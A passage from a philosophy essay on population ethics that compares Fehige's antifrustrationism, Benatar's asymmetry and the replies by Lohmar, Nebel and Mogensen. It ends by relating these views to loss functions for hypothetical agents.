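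An example from Parfit makes it plausible that creating a preference and then satisfying it is no improvement. If someone gave you a harmless drug whose only effect was to make you want more of it, then kept you supplied, you would gain a preference and its satisfaction, but you would seem no better off than if you had never wanted the drug. In *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, Li describes a similar principle about self-interest, that we have no reason to acquire a desire just because it would be satisfied.

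Suppose a person has 1,000 satisfied preferences and one frustrated one, all equally strong. On Fehige's view, only frustrated preferences add to the loss. The table compares this view with one that also subtracts satisfied preferences from the loss.

| Person added | Change in loss if both kinds count | Change in loss on Fehige's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 satisfied, none frustrated | −1,000 | 0 |
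| 1,000 satisfied, 1 frustrated | −999 | +1 |
| None satisfied, 1 frustrated | +1 | +1 |
| None satisfied, 1,000 frustrated | +1,000 | +1,000 |

On Fehige's view, adding a person with 1,000 satisfied preferences and one frustrated preference makes the world worse. Fehige recognises that it would be surprising if one tiny frustration could turn something good into something bad. He replies, in a passage that Knutsson quotes, that the person's existence was never good. A life without frustration is neutral, like a barrel filled to the rim. One frustration makes that life slightly bad, just as taking out a glass of water leaves the barrel slightly less full.

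The barrel comparison explains why the loss is small, but it assumes that value has an upper limit. Someone who thinks a rich life is better than no life will say that more value was possible. More uncomfortably, the table also shows that the person with 1,000 satisfied preferences adds exactly as much loss as someone whose whole life consists of a single disappointment. The drug example gives little support for this result, because wanting a pointless drug is unlike loving music or one's friends.

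If these views simply add up frustrations, they also imply that it is worse for 1,001 people to exist with one frustrated preference each than for one person to exist with 1,000 frustrated preferences and no satisfied ones. A large enough population of people with nearly perfect lives would therefore be worse than one life of complete misery. A defender could hold that no number of small frustrations is as bad as agony, but would then have to give up simple addition.

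Knutsson accepts the underlying picture because he thinks there is no positive welfare. He traces the idea to the Epicureans and to nineteenth-century German philosophers, who described pleasure as the absence of pain, fear and distress. The Center for Reducing Suffering groups antifrustrationism with other "minimalist" views, on which the only thing that matters in itself is having less of something, such as pain, craving or unmet need. If happiness is only the absence of something bad, a person who never exists misses nothing. Nagel holds the opposite view, that experience is itself a benefit.

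### Whether the ranking holds together

Benatar and Fehige differ about trade-offs within a life. Benatar allows pleasure to make up for pain when comparing two lives a person could have, and ignores the pleasure only when comparing a life with never existing. Lohmar presents an objection by Campbell Brown, which we can illustrate with three possibilities for the same person.

| Possibility | Pleasure | Pain |
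|---|---|---|
| Bland life | 2 | 0 |
| Rich life | 1,000 | 1 |
| Never existing | None | None |

Benatar's view violates transitivity. He would rank the rich life above the bland one, and never existing above the rich life, so never existing should be better than the bland life. But he says that the bland life is no worse than never existing, because it contains no pain.

Fehige's antifrustrationism avoids the intransitivity of Benatar's view, but it gives up the sensible trade-offs within a life that Benatar's view allows. If we read the pleasures as satisfied preferences and the pain as a frustrated one, the losses are 0, 1 and 0, which gives a consistent ranking but puts the bland life above the rich one. Similarly, a young person who could develop a thousand fulfilled interests, along with one disappointment, would be better off not doing so unless they already wanted a rich life.

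Lohmar also looks for an account of people and their interests that would justify Benatar's treatment of pleasure. We could consider only people who actually exist, or include those who might have existed. We could judge a situation by the interests people actually have, or by those they would have in it. Lohmar argues that none of the combinations supports Benatar's view. If Ada's interests make it good for her to avoid the headache by not existing, they also make it bad for her to miss the bliss. If we instead judge a world without her by the interests she would have in it, neither absence is good or bad for her, because she would have no interests there.

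Benatar could reply that the difference between pleasure and pain has no deeper explanation. But he criticised McMahan for saying the same about the procreation asymmetry, which Benatar thought needed a deeper explanation.

Lohmar's own objection is that every birth in a chain can be an improvement even though the chain as a whole makes things worse. Suppose each person gains 3 by having a child, and each child's life contains pain that counts as a loss of 1. The parent's gain counts because the parent already exists, but the child's pleasures don't count in favour of creating the child, so the birth has a value of 3 − 1 = 2. Once the child exists, its own gain from having a child counts, so the next birth also has a value of 2. A million births in a row would each be an improvement. But if we assess all million together before the first, only the first parent already exists, so only that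 parent's gain counts, and the total is 3 − 1,000,000 = −999,997.

Benatar could say that the first parent should look ahead and decline to have a child. This would prevent the chain from starting, but it would not explain how a million improvements add up to a disaster. An agent that gives each world a fixed loss cannot judge a series of improvements to be a disaster, because its assessment of a world doesn't depend on who already exists. The objection therefore applies to Benatar but not to Fehige.

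### Lives that can be worse than nothing but not better

Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* (2019) offers a more promising basis for treating happy and unhappy lives differently. It explores the view that existing can be worse for a person than never existing, but not better. Fehige thinks a happy life and no life are equally good, but Nebel thinks they are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

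Nebel starts with conditional desires, such as wanting to scratch your nose if it itches. This desire is satisfied if your nose itches and you scratch it, frustrated if it itches and you can't, and cancelled if it never itches. It is rational to prefer either satisfaction or cancellation to frustration, but you needn't prefer a scratched itch to no itch.

He suggests that everything good for a person is worth wanting for that person's sake only on a condition that requires the person to exist. He calls such things conditional goods. Ada's happy life satisfies them, Tommy's life of agony frustrates them, and never existing cancels them. On this view, Tommy's life is worse for him than never existing, but Ada's life is not better for her than never existing. This explanation is not among the combinations Lohmar rejects, because it depends on what makes things good for people, not on whose interests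 count.

Nebel finds the same pattern in judgements about early death. In one example, an asteroid may kill everyone tomorrow, including Ziggy, a newly conceived embryo, and Addie, who is 20. If both would otherwise live happily to 80, many people think the asteroid would be worse for Addie, even though Ziggy would lose 20 more years. If both would otherwise live in misery to 80, the asteroid seems better for Ziggy than for Addie, because it spares him 20 more years of misery. Nebel's explanation is that Ziggy doesn't yet have the desires and capacities on which most goods depend, so death cancels those goods instead of frustrating them. Pummer's case of Lucy, who dies after one second, relies on the opposite judgement, that such a death is very bad.

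The account is coherent, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that happiness is like scratching an itch. Nebel acknowledges this and says he aims to explain how the view could be true, not to convert its opponents.

This view also seems to lead to Benatar's conclusion that even a mostly happy life is worse than never existing. Such a life contains some frustrations, which make it worse than never existing in some ways, and nothing makes it better in any way. The same problem arises if we create many happy people and one unhappy person, or one person who has a small chance of being miserable. Nebel replies that something can be worse in one way and better in none without being worse overall.

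| World | Ida | Jan | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | Doesn't exist |
| B | 6 | Doesn't exist | 5 |
| C | Doesn't exist | 5 | 6 |

World B is better than world A for Ida and worse for nobody, because Jan's happy life in A is not better for Jan than never existing. Likewise, C is better than B for Kim and worse for nobody, and A is better than C for Jan and worse for nobody. On the principle that a world is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, B would be better than A, C better than B, and A better than C. These rankings form a circle, so the principle must be false if happy lives are incommensurable with non-existence.

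### Mogensen on extinction

*Do not go gentle* (Mogensen 2021) uses a related argument to deny that the procreation asymmetry supports anti-natalism, the view that we should not have children. Nils Holtug had argued that the asymmetry favours human extinction. A few of the billions of future people will be miserable, and their misery counts against creating them. Since the happiness of the rest doesn't count in favour of creating them, it seems better to have no more children.

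Mogensen objects that this assumes that something bad plus something neutral is always bad. Broome's work on greedy neutrality gives supporters of the asymmetry a reason to reject that assumption. Consider three populations:

| Population | Existing person | First new person | Second new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Doesn't exist | Doesn't exist |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

A is not better than B, because B only adds people with lives worth living to A. C seems better than B, because one person has 2 less welfare in C and another has 4 more. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which it isn't. So A is not better than C, even though C adds a life worth not living and the only other life it adds counts as neutral.

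The same reasoning applies within a life. Suppose Davina could have two periods of life at 1 each, or one at 5 followed by one at −1. Benatar says that the first life, which contains no suffering, is no worse than never existing. The second life seems better than the first, and if it is, it cannot be worse than never existing either. Southan, in *Summary*, a short account of Mogensen's paper, points out that Benatar is content with anti-natalism and doesn't need a way to avoid it. But Benatar's conclusion that the second life is worse than never existing would imply the same of the painless one, which he denies. *Benatar and Beyond* (2023) likewise accepts his asymmetry but denies that it is better never to have been.

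Mogensen shows that the asymmetry alone does not make extinction better than survival. It doesn't make survival better either, since the two outcomes are incommensurable. His argument also requires that one person's gain can make up for another's misery. If populations of the same people are ranked by total well-being, the argument extends to much worse cases. Suppose 27 people would each have a well-being of 1, and a change would raise 26 of them to 5 but leave the other in torment at −100. The 26 would gain 104 in total and the other person would lose 101, so the change counts as an improvement. Since creating the 27 people at 1 is no worse than creating nobody, creating the 26 happy people and the tormented one is no worse either. Many people accept the asymmetry because they don't think that happy lives can compensate for torment, and they may prefer to deny that the change is an improvement.

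Mogensen's argument doesn't apply to Fehige's view, on which a satisfied preference is exactly as good as none and so can't cancel anything bad. Fehige can also answer Broome's argument against exact equality, which compared a child at 50 with the same child at 80, by replying that neither life is better if neither contains a frustrated preference.

### Two halves of one preference

The difference between the monotone pattern and its mirror image is easiest to see if we count preferences. Let s be the number of satisfied preferences in a world and f the number of frustrated ones. Simple agents of each kind would have these losses:

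Monotone: L = −s
Never better: L = f
Two-way: L = f − s

The two-way loss is the sum of the monotone agent's loss, which favors happiness, and the never-better agent's loss, which penalizes misery.

| World | Monotone | Two-way | Never better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One person: 1,000 satisfied, 1 frustrated | −1,000 | −999 | 1 |
| One person: none satisfied, 1,000 frustrated | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
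| Both people | −1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |

The monotone agent ranks the empty world as the worst possible, tied with a world of pure misery. The never-better agent ranks it as the best possible, tied with any world without frustration. Fehige writes, in another line Knutsson quotes, that "nothing can be better than an empty world". The two-way agent ranks the empty world below the world with the happy person and above the world with the miserable one.

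Each one-sided agent also makes a choice that most people would reject. The monotone agent would accept any number of tormented people for one more satisfied preference. The never-better agent would turn down a galaxy of delighted people if one of them had a single unfulfilled wish. In the surveys by Caviola and colleagues, the average participant rejected both attitudes. Knutsson, replying to a similar point about anti-natalism, says that a view's seeming implausible to most people is hardly an argument against it. That is partly fair, but the case for the never-better view also rests on judgements about examples.

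Even if no world is better than an empty one, it doesn't follow that emptying ours would be good. Killing people would frustrate their preference to go on living. But an agent that counts only frustrations has to weigh this against all the frustrations of later generations, and might still favour extinction unless it had a separate rule against killing. The monotone agent has the opposite problem, since it has no reason to end even a world of pure misery.

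The two patterns also have different origins. Kosoy's original agents are monotone because they plan for the worst case and can never rule out that a program is running, not because of any argument that misery is harmless. Benatar and Fehige argue about what is good, so changing how an agent forms its beliefs would not affect their arguments.

The choice between the original theory and Ogren's revision would matter a great deal to a never-better agent, which holds that no added life is an improvement. In the original theory, the worst case for this agent is always that every program on the list is running. If the outputs of programs are fixed, L_max is then the same for every world, and the agent has no reason to prevent any life. A two-way agent in that theory can still act on its liking for happy minds, but a never-better agent has no such liking. Under Ogren's revision, the never-better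 agent could act to keep a miserable program from running, and it would also act to prevent a happy program with a single frustrated wish.
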